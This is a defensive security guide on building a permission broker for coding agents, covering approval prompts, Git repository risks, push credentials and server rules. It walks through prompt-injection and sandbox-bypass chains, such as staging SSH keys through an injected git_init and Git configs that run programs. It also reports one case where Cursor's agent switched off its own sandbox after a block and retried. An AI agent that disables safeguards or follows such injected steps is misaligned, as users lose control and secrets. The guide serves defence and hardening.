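The link can change while Ana is deciding, so even an accurate prompt can lead to a write to the wrong file unless the broker ties her approval to what it displayed. It can do this with a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from a file's contents.

1. The broker opens the target for reading and keeps the handle. It records the file's device and inode numbers and a hash of its current contents.
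2. It builds the prompt from that file and the proposed contents, and records a hash of the proposed contents too.
3. When the user approves, it resolves the requested path again and compares the target and both hashes with its record. If anything differs, it discards the approval and asks again.
4. It writes the approved contents with the `replace` operation from the previous section, then discards the approval.

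For a new file, the broker records the parent directory, the name and the fact that nothing in that directory has that name yet. For a read, it only needs to record the target, and it returns the contents through the handle it already has.

Options like "don't ask again" create a longer-lasting risk. If the broker saves the link's name, the approval will apply to whatever that name points to later. The researcher in 송's article points out that, in some permission modes, the extension lets the agent rename files in the workspace without asking. An agent could then give a dangerous link a name the user already considers safe. Saving the resolved target avoids this. The saved rule should also be as narrow as the request. In March 2026, Anthropic corrected an "always allow" option that suggested overly broad rules for shell commands.

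### The cost of asking

Each additional prompt makes users more likely to stop reading prompts. Maor Dokhanian, the Wiz researcher behind GhostApproval, said in IT Brew's *Coding assistants can be tricked by malicious symlinks* that some developers give their tools full permission to run anything and change any file. A well-designed prompt doesn't help those developers.

Vendors' changes suggest that they consider prompts a burden. Two Claude Code releases, three days apart in March 2026, added 17 commands to the list of those that run without approval, and Anthropic said it added six of them to reduce prompts. By June, it had extended "auto mode", which replaces permission prompts with background safety checks, to customers who use Claude through other cloud providers.

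On November 3, Anthropic added a check that asked the user before a web or shell request sent their account's email address over the network. On November 9, it replaced the prompt with a block on a much smaller set of shell commands. According to the release notes, other commands and scheduled runs would no longer stop at the prompt.

This evidence shows that vendors remove prompts when they interrupt too much work. It doesn't measure how carefully people read prompts or how many harmful requests they approve. Removing prompts can also cause errors. One of those March releases fixed some cases where Claude Code wrongly allowed file writes without asking, and some where it asked unnecessarily about redirections.

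### What to refuse without asking

An approval prompt is useful when the user has information the broker lacks, such as whether the current task needs a file in a shared folder. It is much less useful when the right answer is almost always no.

| Request | Response |
|---|---|
| Ordinary file in the workspace | Allow, or ask if the user wants to review every edit |
| Ordinary file outside, with the user present | Refuse by default, or ask with the full prompt |
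| File covered by a deny rule, a credential or a start-up file | Refuse |
| The agent's own settings, or a request to turn off the sandbox | Refuse, and leave the change to the user |
| Path that the broker can't resolve, or change that it can't display in full | Refuse |
| Anything that needs a prompt when nobody is there to answer | Refuse, and let the agent continue with other work |

The link-resolution procedure described earlier refuses every path that leads outside the workspace. The second row allows an exception for products that want one, as Zed's *agent* change does. A user who regularly needs a shared folder can add it to the workspace once to avoid repeated prompts.

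According to Anthropic, Claude Code now has a setting, `permissions.blockWritesOutsideWorkingDirectories`, that makes the Write, Edit and NotebookEdit tools refuse paths outside the working directories in every permission mode. It doesn't cover shell commands, which still need the sandbox. Another setting, `permissions.denyInsteadOfPrompting`, refuses any request that would have waited for an answer and lets the agent carry on. That suits automated test machines, where the usual alternative is to approve everything.

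A refusal must still apply when the agent tries another way. In a test that Help Net Security describes, Cursor's sandbox blocked a command, and the agent turned the sandbox off and tried again, although nothing in the attacker's page had told it to. The user could approve the command with a single keypress. Cursor fixed the flaw on 1 October 2026. A broker can prevent this more generally by keeping the sandbox setting out of the agent's reach and remembering what it has refused, so that it doesn't present the same command to the user as a new request.

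## Repository commands that read files or run programs

A broker can refuse to open a file and still reveal its contents through Git. Git reads files when it stages them, keeps copies that a rule for the original file may not cover, and can run programs named in the repository's configuration. A broker therefore has to treat a repository command as a file request, and sometimes also as a request to run a program.

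### Where Git keeps its copies

Four parts of a repository matter here.

- The working tree contains the ordinary files that the developer and the agent edit.
- The index lists the files that will make up the next commit. Staging a file adds it to this list.
- The object database, normally in `.git/objects`, stores file contents as objects, each named after a hash of what it contains.
- The repository configuration, normally in `.git/config`, holds settings such as the addresses of remote repositories. Some settings name a program for Git to run.

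When an agent stages `src/config`, Git reads the file, stores a compressed copy in the object database and records the copy's name in the index. A staged diff then compares the index with the last commit. It reads the stored copy without opening the original file, so a path check at that point is too late.

### Two flaws in Anthropic's Git MCP server

Anthropic's Git MCP server offers Git operations to an agent as tools. Most of these tools needed an existing repository, but `git_init` would create one in any directory the server could reach, according to MITRE's *mcp-server-git's unrestricted git_init tool allows repository creation at arbitrary filesystem locations* (2025). Huang and colleagues explain how this flaw, CVE-2025-68143, could expose a private key:

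1. Injected text leads the agent to call `git_init` on a sensitive directory, such as the one that holds the user's SSH keys. The server creates an empty repository there but doesn't read the keys.
2. The agent stages the keys, and Git copies them into the new object database.
3. The agent asks for a staged diff. The repository has no earlier commit, so the diff shows every line of the keys as new text.

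Anthropic removed `git_init` in version 2025.9.25 because it intended the server to work only on existing repositories. Users could name a permitted repository with the `--repository` option, but GitLab's *CVE-2025-68145* (2025) records that later calls could use a different one, so even after the removal an attacker could reach other repositories on the disk. Version 2025.12.18 fixed this by resolving symbolic links in the permitted and requested paths before comparing them.

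The second flaw, CVE-2026-27735, involved a legitimate repository and a file outside it:

1. The agent calls `git_add` on the repository, with a file path that uses ".." to lead outside.
2. The server passes the path to GitPython, a Python library for working with Git. The library doesn't check that the path stays inside the repository, and copies the file into the object database.
3. A staged diff returns the contents to the agent, or a commit and push send them to another machine.

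OSV's *GHSA-vjqx-cfc4-9h6v* (2026) explains that Anthropic's fix, in version 2026.1.14, stages files with Git's command-line program, which rejects files outside the working tree. Git also refuses to stage a file through a linked directory, but it can't recognise a hard link to an outside file. Huang and colleagues ran the `git_add` attack against the old version and found that a sandbox stopped it. They confirmed the `git_init` flaw only by analysing the source code.

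The two flaws need different containment checks. Suppose Ana's workspace, `/home/ana/project`, contains two repositories, `app` and `billing`.

| Request | Inside the workspace? | Inside the repository it names? |
|---|---|---|
| Create a repository in `/home/ana/.ssh` | No | Yes, because that directory becomes the repository |
| Stage a key in the new repository | No | Yes |
| Stage `../billing/prices.csv` from `app` | Yes | No |
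| Stage `main.py` from `app` | Yes | Yes |

The broker should allow only the last request. A new repository has no root until the request succeeds, so only the workspace can limit where the agent creates it. If the broker checked only the repository root, it would accept the keys in the second row.

For `git_add`, checking that a file is inside the workspace isn't enough. The agent may be allowed to read the price list in the third row, but staging it from `app` would copy it into another repository's history, which may have different readers. Checking only against the repository root isn't always enough either, because Git looks for a repository in the current directory and then in each parent. If the workspace is one folder of a larger repository, the root is above the workspace. A broker should therefore check on every call that the file is inside both the workspace and the repository.

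### Committed copies of a forbidden file

A deny rule for `.env` protects the file in the working tree. If someone has committed that file, its contents are also in the object database, where the rule doesn't apply.

Cursor hides the files listed in `.cursorignore` from its agent. *Sandbox .cursorignore bypass*, a report on Cursor's user forum, describes a way around this in a Linux container. The sandbox replaced a hidden file with an empty one, and Cursor's built-in tools refused to read it, but the agent could still get the committed version by running an ordinary Git command without the user's approval. Filtering Git commands wouldn't be enough to prevent this, because Git stores committed content in files that any script can decompress.

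Cursor confirmed the gap in its reply and said it had asked its team to extend the protection. Until then, Cursor recommends adding `.git/objects/**` and `.git/modules/**` to `.cursorignore`. The second directory holds the data of submodules, which are repositories nested inside another repository. Blocking all of `.git` doesn't work, because the sandbox needs some of its files to start.

Git can't show history or make a commit without its object database, so a broker that blocks the objects inside the sandbox has to run Git for the agent as a separate service. The broker can then apply the deny rules to file paths in any commit the agent requests, and refuse requests that identify a file's object by its hash, because these contain no path to check.

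Even this misses an old copy stored under a different name. Deleting the file in a new commit leaves the earlier copy in the repository, and so does Git's sparse checkout, which omits selected files from the working tree. If someone stages a secret and then unstages it, Git normally keeps the staged copy for at least two weeks. The reliable remedy for a committed password is to replace it.

### Git directories outside ".git"

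Many rules protect Git's settings by blocking writes to `.git/config`, but `.git` can be a text file that points to a Git directory elsewhere.

One common case is a linked worktree, a second working tree for the same repository, which lets an agent work on one branch while the developer uses another. Both trees share the main repository's configuration, hooks and object database. If the agent's workspace is the linked tree, this shared data lies outside the workspace, but Git must write to some of it to make a commit. A sandbox that allows writes to the whole main `.git` directory so that commits work also lets the agent change the configuration.

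Git can also create a repository with its data in a directory of any name. Cohen (2026), in *The Week of Sandbox Escapes Day 4*, used this feature to get around Cursor's macOS sandbox, whose rule matched only paths ending in `.git/config`. A sandboxed agent could create a repository with its configuration under another name. Cursor's Git extension found the new repository automatically and ran Git on it outside the sandbox, and Git then ran a program named in the configuration.

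Cursor had assumed that protecting one path would protect every repository's settings. It patched the flaw in version 3.0.0, according to Cohen and colleagues.

Cohen recommends protecting whatever directory a `.git` file points to, and not trusting a repository that appears during a session until the user confirms it. The second measure is stronger because a sandboxed command can create a directory with any name and later turn it into a repository, so no list of protected paths can be complete.

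When a session starts, a broker can get the paths of the Git directory and the shared directory from Git and record them. It should also record the path of the working tree, because the `core.worktree` setting can make Git use a different directory for the repository's files.

### How configuration makes Git run programs

Git lets a repository's settings name programs so that projects can automate their work. These are the settings most likely to affect a broker's ordinary Git commands:

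| Setting | When Git runs the program |
|---|---|
| `core.fsmonitor` | When it looks for changed files, as in `git status` |
| Hooks, in `.git/hooks` or the directory that `core.hooksPath` names | Before or after events such as a commit, merge or checkout |
| A filter's `clean` command | When it stages a file or compares it with a stored copy |
| A filter's `smudge` command | When it writes a stored file into the working tree |
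| `core.editor` | When it needs text, such as a commit message |
| `gpg.program` | When it signs a commit |

Other settings name programs that display diffs or connect to remote repositories.

An ordinary clone doesn't copy these settings. Git copies the commits and branches, but it writes a new `.git/config` on the developer's machine and leaves out the source repository's hooks. Fetching and pulling don't copy the config or hooks either. According to Francisco Rosales, a researcher quoted in grith's *A Git Config Key Ran Code in Seven Coding Agents*, an attacker instead needs a way to deliver a folder with its `.git` directory already inside. That could be a zip file, a shared drive, a synchronised folder or a USB stick.

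This limits the attack, but a clone isn't always safe. GitLab's *DeepSeek-Reasonix* (2026) points out that an agent under an attacker's influence can write the settings into a repository that the developer cloned normally. A project's set-up script can do something similar. For example, the JavaScript tool Husky sets `core.hooksPath` so that Git runs scripts tracked in the project, and each later pull can bring new ones.

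A clone can also contain a bare repository among its ordinary files. A bare repository has no working tree and keeps its configuration and hooks in its top directory, where Git can track them like any other files. VPNCentral's *Cursor AI coding agent flaw lets malicious repositories run code* reports that researchers at the security company Novee hid a hook this way, and that the hook ran when Cursor's agent used Git in that directory. Cursor published an advisory in February 2026.

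### GitSpawn

On 1 September 2026, Rosales and his company, Manifold Security, published GitSpawn, a set of eight findings in seven coding agents. In most of the cases whose details are public, the agent ran a command such as `git status` to find the current branch and any changed files, and Git ran the program named in `core.fsmonitor`.

The agent's own code started Git, outside the sandbox that confined the model's commands and without an approval prompt. The model played no part, so there was no prompt injection for it to resist. According to *The repo someone sent you can run code before you read it* (Heaton, 2026), the program ran in Claude Code and Hermes Agent before the user had accepted the prompt to trust the workspace, in Qwen Code before the user had logged in, and in Grok Build on the first keystroke.

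| Product | Status at publication |
|---|---|
| Claude Code, at start-up | Fixed in 2.1.196 |
| Claude Code, cloud review command | Open in 2.1.252 |
| Codex CLI | Fixed in 0.131.0 (CVE-2026-19592) |
| Cursor | Fixed, but with no public advisory |
| Goose | Fixed in 1.44.0 (CVE-2026-72718) |
| Grok Build | Open in 1.0.13 |
| Hermes Agent | Open in 0.21.0 (CVE-2026-71963) |
| Qwen Code | Open in 0.22.3 |

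Users of the last three products should assume that the flaw remains until the vendor names a fixed version. Until then, they should use a disposable environment without credentials to open any repository that arrived as a folder.

According to *Opening the Folder Was the Exploit* (paddo, 2026), the security company Sonar had already reported the `core.fsmonitor` flaw in Claude Code, and Anthropic had fixed it in version 2.0.71, before Manifold found it again in June. When paddo opened an untrusted repository in the non-interactive mode of version 2.1.259, the program in the configuration didn't run.

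The cloud review command is harder to judge, because it involves a different setting that Manifold hasn't named. grith concluded that Anthropic had closed this path too, after finding text in the program files of versions 2.1.263 to 2.1.266 that turns off `core.fsmonitor`, hooks and implicit bare repositories. That text shows that some Git calls include these protections, but not that the review command does, or that they cover the unnamed setting. The same search found no such text in Codex, even though OpenAI had fixed it.

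### Removing settings or waiting for trust

Justin Steven, a security researcher, had described the `core.fsmonitor` problem in March 2022. VS Code had already changed its behaviour in version 1.63.1 so that it runs no Git commands until the user trusts the workspace. paddo compares this with Anthropic's approach, which removes dangerous settings from individual Git calls. Anthropic added the cloud review command after Sonar's finding, without all the protections it needed.

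Waiting for the user's trust protects even against dangerous settings that nobody has thought of, but only until the user grants it. Removing dangerous settings still helps after that, provided the developers know all of them and remove them for every call.

The list can become long. OpenAI responded by publishing three CVEs on the same day, which paddo matches to three different settings: `core.fsmonitor`, `core.hooksPath`, and one that selects a file's filter.

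Filters are especially hard to cover because they have no fixed names. A tracked `.gitattributes` file assigns files to a filter, and the configuration defines the filter's command under a name its author chose. GitLab found that DeepSeek-Reasonix, a desktop Git client for developers who work with AI assistants, removed several dangerous settings on every call but not the `clean` command. A comment in its source code mentioned the gap. The maintainers fixed this flaw, CVE-2026-102437, in Studio 2.21.0 and npm package 1.39.3. GitLab says several other widely used agents have the same kind of flaw, and that it will name them once they have fixes.

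A broker should run no Git commands until the user trusts the workspace, and should then send every Git call through one shared function that removes the dangerous settings.

### Trusting the name of a command or program

Codex CLI let the agent run some Git commands without approval because they seemed only to read data. One was `git show`, which normally displays a commit. In a finding called GitPwned, Cohen and colleagues used the command's arguments to run code. Codex had classified commands as harmless by name alone. OpenAI fixed the flaw in version 0.95.0 and paid a bounty for a high-severity bug.

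The Git MCP server had a related flaw in its `git_diff` and `git_checkout` tools, which were meant to take the name of a commit or branch but passed any text to Git. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Mcp-Server-Git package* explains that Git would treat a value that looked like an option as one, and that such a value could make `git_diff` overwrite a file. Since version 2025.12.18, the server has rejected values that begin with a hyphen and checked that other values refer to something in the repository.

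When a program starts `git` without a full path, the operating system looks for it in a list of directories called the search path, so changing the list can change which program runs. Datadog Security Labs' *Before the first prompt* (2026) reports that a project's Claude Code settings could change this list. Because Claude Code started `git` by name, it then ran a program from the repository instead of the installed Git, before the user had typed a prompt.

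The attack worked only after the user had trusted the project. But Claude Code's project settings are stored in an ordinary tracked file, so an attacker can deliver them in a normal clone. Datadog Security Labs does not name a version that fixes the problem, and advises developers to treat trusting a project like running its set-up script.

### What Git's own safety settings cover

Git has two settings that limit which repositories it will use, but neither inspects the configuration for dangerous commands.

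Git normally refuses to work in a repository that belongs to another user, unless the `safe.directory` setting lists it. This check protects people who share a machine, where someone else could place a repository in a folder above theirs. It doesn't protect against a repository unpacked from a zip file, because the files usually belong to the developer who unpacked them. Setting `safe.directory` to `*` turns the check off everywhere. People sometimes do this to silence the error in containers, where the user running Git doesn't match the repository's owner.

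When the other setting, `safe.bareRepository`, is set to `explicit`, Git uses a bare repository only if the caller names its Git directory. Git has had this option since version 2.38, but it is off by default. In grith's test on Git 2.43.0, the setting blocked a bare repository hidden in a working tree but did not stop an ordinary repository with a hostile configuration from running a program. Turning off `core.fsmonitor` for that one command did stop the program from running.

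| How the hostile setting arrives | Ownership check | `safe.bareRepository=explicit` |
|---|---|---|
| In an archive that the developer unpacks | No protection | No protection |
| In a folder that belongs to another user | Refuses, unless listed in `safe.directory` | No protection |
| In a bare repository among a clone's files | No protection | Refuses |
| From an agent that edits a normal clone's configuration | No protection | No protection |

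A repository can't weaken either setting in its own configuration, because Git reads both only from the system configuration, the user's configuration or the command line. But Git skips the checks they control if the caller names the Git directory explicitly. A broker that does this needs its own check of whether the directory can be trusted.

### A policy for running Git

The broker should offer the agent a small set of Git operations and build each command itself. In this pseudocode, `fields` are separate values such as a commit, a list of paths or a message.

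```
when the user has trusted the workspace:
    for each repository that the user confirms:
        record its working tree, Git directory and shared directory
        block agent writes to its configuration and hooks

run_git(repository, operation, fields):
    refuse if repository is not on record
    refuse if operation is not on the permitted list
    convert each commit name to a full commit hash
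    check each path against the repository, workspace and deny rules
    build the list of arguments from the fields
    start Git by its full path, in a sandbox, with
        a new environment
        the recorded Git directory and working tree
        dangerous settings overridden
        hooks disabled
```

The broker should run Git from a path that the agent can't write to, such as `/usr/bin/git`. On macOS, the program at that path is a launcher, and an environment variable can change which copy of Git it starts, so the broker shouldn't pass on the environment it inherited. It can instead set a short search path of system directories, an empty home directory and its own Git settings file, then add only the variables it needs. Datadog Security Labs warns that a list of dangerous variables will always be incomplete, because any program can give a variable its own meaning.

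A repository's Git settings override those in the broker's user-level settings file, so the broker has to pass safe values on the command line, which overrides both. It should turn off `core.fsmonitor` and commit signing, and supply the commit message itself so that Git doesn't open an editor.

The broker can list the filters that the Git configuration defines and override the commands for each one. Some projects need a filter, most often Git LFS, which keeps large files outside the repository. If the broker blanks the LFS filter, Git may commit the whole file or stop with an error. The broker can instead supply the standard LFS command from its own settings.

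Pointing `core.hooksPath` at an empty directory that the agent can't write to disables Git's hook scripts. This includes useful ones, such as a script that formats code before a commit, but the broker can run these separately as ordinary commands in the sandbox. New versions of Git may add other ways to define a hook or specify a program for Git to run, so developers should review the configuration overrides with each upgrade.

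The broker should pass arguments to Git as a list, without a shell, and put `--` before any paths so that Git can't read them as options. Converting each commit name to a hash also rejects values that look like options or refer to a single file's object.

Git accepts patterns as well as file names. A request for `.en?` doesn't match a deny rule for `.env` as text, but Git would expand it to that file. Setting `GIT_LITERAL_PATHSPECS` prevents this by making Git treat the characters literally. The broker should also expand directories into file paths itself, because staging a whole folder could otherwise include a forbidden file.

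**Permitted operations.** A list for routine work can be short:

| Operation | What the agent may supply | Additional check |
|---|---|---|
| Show status | Nothing | Leave out the names of denied files |
| Show history | A commit, a path and a maximum number of entries | Apply the deny rules to the path |
| Read a committed file | A commit and a path | Apply the deny rules to the path |
| Show a diff | Up to two commits and a list of paths | Apply the deny rules to every path |
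| Stage files | A list of paths | Check each path as for a read, and refuse files with several hard links |
| Commit | A message | Confirm that the index contains no denied file |

Refusing to stage files with several hard links is practical, because the source files an agent stages rarely have more than one. Only the user should change configuration, create repositories, or add worktrees or submodules.

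As a backstop for whatever this policy misses, the sandbox should block Git and any program it starts from accessing credentials and, for these operations, the network. It should also make Git's configuration and hooks read-only. The agent's shell needs the same limits because a command there can run Git directly and bypass the broker's list.

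## Limits on branches, remotes and push credentials

A commit stays on Ana's machine until someone pushes it. A push copies commits to a repository elsewhere, usually on a hosting service such as GitHub or GitLab, where colleagues can download them and automated builds can run the code. Ana can undo a bad commit while it is still local, but she can't delete copies that other people have already downloaded.

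### What a push names

Written out in full, a push has four parts:

```
git push --no-follow-tags origin 9f3c2a1:refs/heads/agent/task-417
```

`--no-follow-tags` is an option, `origin` is the remote (a short name for the server's address), `9f3c2a1` is the source commit, and the text after the colon is the destination branch. People often type only `git push`, and Git fills in the rest from its configuration.

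**The remote address.** Git looks up `origin` in its configuration, which can list one or more separate addresses for pushes. Git pushes to all of them. The `insteadOf` setting rewrites the beginning of any matching address, even one the user typed in full. A broker that reads only the command therefore can't tell where the data will go.

When the broker pushes a commit, Git also sends every ancestor that the server lacks. If the agent started from Ana's unpublished branch, pushing a one-line fix publishes her unfinished work too. The push also includes any password added in one of those commits, even if the next commit deleted it. The broker should identify the commit by its full hash, because a name such as `HEAD` can refer to a different commit by the time Git sends it.

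A server normally lets a branch move only to a commit that descends from its current one, but a forced update removes this restriction. If the server's branch contains commits A, B and C, and the agent force-pushes a commit built on B, then C disappears from the branch. Searching the push command for the word "force" won't catch every destructive push, because a plus sign before the source in a refspec also forces the update, and an empty source deletes the branch.

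A push can also target a tag, a name that usually marks a release. Many projects publish a package when someone pushes a new tag, and other projects may download whatever the tag points to. OSV's *GHSA-8q5r-mmjf-575q* (2026) reports that users who hadn't pinned Anthropic's GitHub Action to an exact version received a security fix automatically. An attacker who can move such a tag can deliver hostile code in the same way.

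When `push.recurseSubmodules` is set to `on-demand`, Git also pushes new submodule commits to the submodules' own remotes, so one command can change several repositories. Editing `.gitmodules` can change where colleagues later download a submodule from, but it doesn't push anything elsewhere.

### Options that run programs

Argument injection in Codex and the Git MCP server could make a Git command run code or overwrite a file. Corgea's *Claude Code Command Validation Bypass Allows Arbitrary Code Execution* covers another case, CVE-2025-66032, in which Claude Code misread short options and accepted a dangerous command as read-only. Users on automatic updates have the fix.

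Elad Meged of Novee Security found a similar flaw in how Claude Code's GitHub Action, which runs the agent in automated builds, used `git push`. The action allowed pushes without approval because nobody is present during a build to approve them. Witts (2026) reports in *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* that Anthropic's 23 checks for command injection treated an option's value as an ordinary string, but Git treated it as the path of a program and ran it. Meged demonstrated this on Anthropic's repository with the default settings. Anthropic responded by removing the action's shell access, and Witts reports that all the flaws Meged found now have patches.

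The Git push flaw doesn't appear to have a CVE number. CVE-2026-54316 comes from the same research but concerns Claude Code's WebFetch tool, and SC Media describes the two flaws separately. OSV's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026) explains that the tool could open any address on huggingface.co without asking, including repositories that an attacker controlled. The site publishes download counts, so a prompt-injected agent could reveal a secret through its choice of files to request. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026) rates the flaw as medium severity, and Anthropic fixed it in version 2.1.163.

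The WebFetch flaw is still relevant to pushes because anyone can open an account on a public hosting service. A rule that allows pushes to `github.com` therefore also allows them to an attacker's repository there. The broker has to approve a particular repository, and it should choose the push options itself.

### Keeping the credential away from the agent

A push needs a credential, and developers' machines often make one available to every program. The credential may be a token stored in the remote address in `.git/config` or in an environment variable. A credential helper returns credentials to any process that requests them. An SSH agent holds keys and signs logins on request without revealing the keys, but any process that can reach the agent can still log in.

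Clawdbytes (2026), a news digest, summarises research by the security company BeyondTrust into a flaw in how Codex handled branch names. Codex cloned repositories with a GitHub token in the remote address, and its set-up script put the branch name into a shell command without checking it. A malicious branch name could therefore run code that read the token. The researchers padded the name with wide spaces so that Codex's web page appeared to show the ordinary `main` branch.

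Checking the branch name would have prevented that attack, but keeping the token elsewhere would also have limited the damage from any other code that ran there. The broker should hold the credential in a process that the agent can't inspect, on another machine or under another user account. A separate process under Ana's account is enough only if a sandbox blocks the agent's access to that process's files and memory.

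The broker must also withhold anything the agent could exchange for a credential. The Next Web's *A single GitHub issue could have hijacked Anthropic’s own Claude Code action* describes a flaw in which values in the agent's environment could be exchanged for a token with full write access to the repository. Anthropic fixed it in version 1.0.94 of the action.

### A push request, step by step

The agent supplies a repository, a branch and a commit. The broker compares them with what it recorded at the start of the task.

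```
when the user starts a task:
    record the repository's ID and address on the server
    record base, a commit that the server already has
    record private, the local commits that the server lacks
    choose a new branch name, such as agent/task-417
    old = none

push(repository, branch, commit):
    refuse if repository or branch is not the recorded one
    refuse if commit is not a full commit hash
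    import commit and its history into the broker's own repository
    refuse if commit does not descend from old,
        or from base if old is none
    refuse if its history includes a commit in private
    refuse if the export gate rejects the new commits
    get a short-lived token for the repository's ID
    send commit to the recorded address and branch,
        only if the branch on the server is still at old
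    if the server accepts: old = commit
```

The ID matters because a repository's name can later refer to a different repository. GitHub redirects the old address after a rename, but the redirect stops if someone creates a new repository under the old name. The numeric ID stays the same after a rename, and the broker can request a token for that ID. If the address then leads to a different repository, the token gives no write access to it.

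The agent may have changed the configuration of the original repository, so the broker imports the commit into its own repository, whose settings the agent can't edit. This avoids rewritten addresses, hooks and automatic submodule pushes. Git can pack the commit and its history into a single file, called a bundle, inside the sandbox for the broker to load. A submodule needs a separate request with its own recorded repository.

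The `private` list catches a merge that brings in Ana's unpublished commits, but not a copy of one of those commits under a new hash, so the export gate still has to inspect the content.

The broker chooses the branch name because other software may use it unsafely. GitHub Security Lab (2025) reported a release script that inserted a branch name into its code, so anyone who could choose the name could run commands in the build. Lower-case letters, digits, hyphens and one slash are enough for a task branch's name.

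For the final comparison, the broker can use Git's `--force-with-lease` option, which makes a push fail if the server's branch isn't at the expected commit. The broker has to state that commit explicitly, because otherwise Git uses its local record of the server's branch, which a background fetch may have updated since the broker's check. The option also permits rewritten history when the expected commit matches, so the broker still needs the descent check.

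Suppose the server's `main` branch is at commit B and the agent has made commit C on top of it.

The agent asks to push commit C to `agent/task-417` in `app`, and the broker allows it. The repository and branch match the record, C descends from commit B, the history contains nothing private, and the export gate finds no problem. The branch doesn't exist on the server yet, as the broker expected, so the server creates it at C.

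The agent reads a comment on a bug report saying that the fix is urgent and must go straight to `main`, and asks the broker to push C there. The broker refuses at the first check, before requesting a token. It accepts only one branch name, so it doesn't have to recognise every way of writing `main`.

Ana finds a mistake in commit C and pushes a correction, D, to the task branch from her laptop. The agent hasn't seen D and makes its next commit, E, on top of C. E passes the broker's checks because it descends from C, the last commit the broker pushed. But the server's branch is now at D, so the server refuses the push and Ana's correction stays on the branch. The broker can then fetch D, record it as `old` and ask the agent to build on it.

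### How three hosted agents limit pushes

GitHub's Copilot coding agent, Claude Code on the web and OpenAI's cloud version of Codex run on the vendor's machines and connect to the user's repositories. The table shows their default limits as the vendors' documentation described them in late 2025. These products change often, so a team should check the current settings before relying on these limits.

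| | Copilot coding agent | Claude Code on the web | Codex cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repository | The one in which the user assigned the task | Those the user connects and selects for the session | The one the user connects to the Codex environment |
| Branch | A new `copilot/` branch, or the branch of the pull request where the user called it | The session's working branch | The agent returns a change, and the user decides whether to open a pull request |
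| Credential | The agent can't run `git push` itself | A limited credential in the sandbox, which a proxy exchanges for the real one | The agent doesn't push. Codex removes the user's configured secrets before the agent starts work |
| Builds | Wait until someone with write access approves them | Follow the repository's settings | Follow the repository's settings once the user opens a pull request |

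A pull request, which GitLab calls a merge request, is a proposal to merge one branch into another.

Claude Code's proxy is the closest of the three to the broker described above. An attacker who steals the credential from the sandbox can use it only through the proxy, which checks the branch before adding the real token. Limiting the agent to one branch doesn't by itself prevent a forced update of that branch, so the check against the old commit is still worthwhile.

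Codex takes the simplest approach, because its agent never pushes and so doesn't need a push credential. The user has to act after each task, which is fine for a single fix but inconvenient if the agent should respond to review comments on its own. BeyondTrust's finding shows that the platform has to protect the token it uses to clone the repository, even if the agent never pushes.

Of the three, only Copilot's default also covers the builds that follow a push. GitHub can do this easily because it runs the agent, the repository and the build service.

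### Rules on the server

A local broker controls only the requests that pass through it. The agent might find another way to push, such as a script, an MCP server or the hosting service's web interface. In *A Claude Code deny rule missed 5 ways to git push*, rulestack reports that a Claude Code rule against `git push` missed 5 of the 14 forms of the command that the developer tried. A local Git hook caught all five, but two options skip the hook.

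A server rule applies to all these routes, because every change to the shared branch has to go through the server. It also applies if an attacker steals the token and uses it from another machine. These are the most useful rules for a repository that an agent works on:

| Server rule | What it prevents if the broker fails |
|---|---|
| Require a pull request and an approval for `main` | The agent changing `main` directly |
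| Block forced updates and deletions on shared branches | Loss of other people's commits |
| Let only release staff create, move or delete tags | An unauthorised or altered release |
| Cancel approvals when new commits arrive | The agent adding code after the review |
| Limit the agent's account to branches under `agent/` | Changes to a colleague's branch |

On GitHub, a team can set most of these in a ruleset, a group of rules that applies to matching branches or tags. On a self-hosted Git server, the settings `receive.denyNonFastForwards` and `receive.denyDeletes` block forced updates and deletions on every branch.

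The agent should have its own account, without administrator rights or permission to bypass the rules. If it pushes with Ana's credential, the server gives it all the exceptions that Ana has.

Hosting services often stop people from approving their own changes. If the agent has a separate account, however, the agent is the author, so Ana can approve work that she asked for and no second person has to read it. GitLab (2026) says that its approval policies can prevent both the agent and the developer who prompted it from merging the work without a designated approver. Similarly, GitHub's documentation says that the person who requests a change from Copilot can't supply a required approval.

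Short-lived tokens limit the damage from a leak. A GitHub App, an integration with its own identity, can request a token that works only for chosen repositories and permissions. The token expires after an hour, so one found in an old log is useless. Expiry gives less protection against an injected agent, which can use the token within seconds. GitHub can't restrict such a token to one branch. Permission to write a repository's contents covers all its branches and tags and allows merging pull requests, so the broker and the server's rules have to enforce the branch limit.

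Server rules also have gaps. Some services can reject a push that contains a file with a forbidden name, such as `.claude/settings.local.json`, where Claude Code saves approved commands, sometimes with a token in them. GitLab's *How to prevent leaks from Claude Code's 'Don't ask again' file* cites the security company Apiiro, which counted 104,185 copies of the file in public repositories, 1,122 of which held at least one secret. GitLab's rule blocks the file on every branch, but only when a push adds it, so it doesn't check changes to a copy that the repository already tracks. A rule set for a group of projects also applies only to projects created afterwards, so administrators have to add it to the existing ones.

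The server software can also have flaws. iTnews' *GitHub patches critical 'git push' remote code execution bug* reports that Wiz found a way to run code on GitHub's servers through malicious push options, which are short pieces of text that Git passes to the server. GitHub fixed its public service on 4 March 2026, the day it received the bug report, and released a patch for self-hosted servers on 10 March. GitHub says in *Securing the git push pipeline* that it found no exploitation. Any logged-in user could have tried this attack, which is another reason for the broker to refuse push options from the agent.

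### Builds that a push starts

Pushing to a permitted branch can start an automated build. According to Microsoft, the machine that runs the build, called a runner, may receive cloud credentials, package publishing tokens, keys for outside services and `GITHUB_TOKEN`, the token that GitHub creates for each build job. A broker that keeps these secrets from the agent can still let it push code that runs on a machine holding them.

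GitHub reads build instructions from files in `.github/workflows`, and a build started by a push uses the version in the pushed commit. An agent that can edit those files can change what the build does and which of the repository's secrets it requests. Limiting the build to `main` in the file doesn't prevent this, because the agent can remove the limit. GitHub rejects changes to these files from an app that lacks the "workflows" permission, so the agent's token shouldn't have that permission. Even without it, the agent can edit a test script that an existing build runs, so it is just as important to keep secrets out of test builds.

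A build can also be unsafe if it takes its instructions from a trusted branch but loads files from the agent's branch. OSV's *CVE-2026-47751* describes this flaw in Anthropic's GitHub Action. When someone ran the action on a pull request, it loaded the Claude Code and MCP settings from that request's branch, so the pull request's author could run code and steal the build's secrets. Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 1.0.74, which restores those settings from the pull request's target branch.

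These settings reduce the risk:

| Setting | Effect |
|---|---|
| Require approval before builds of the agent's work start | Someone can read the change first |
| Keep release secrets in a GitHub environment limited to `main`, or in GitLab's protected variables | Builds of a task branch don't receive them |
| Require a reviewer for the release environment | A merge alone doesn't publish anything |
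| Make `GITHUB_TOKEN` read-only by default | A test build can't push or merge unless its instructions request more rights |
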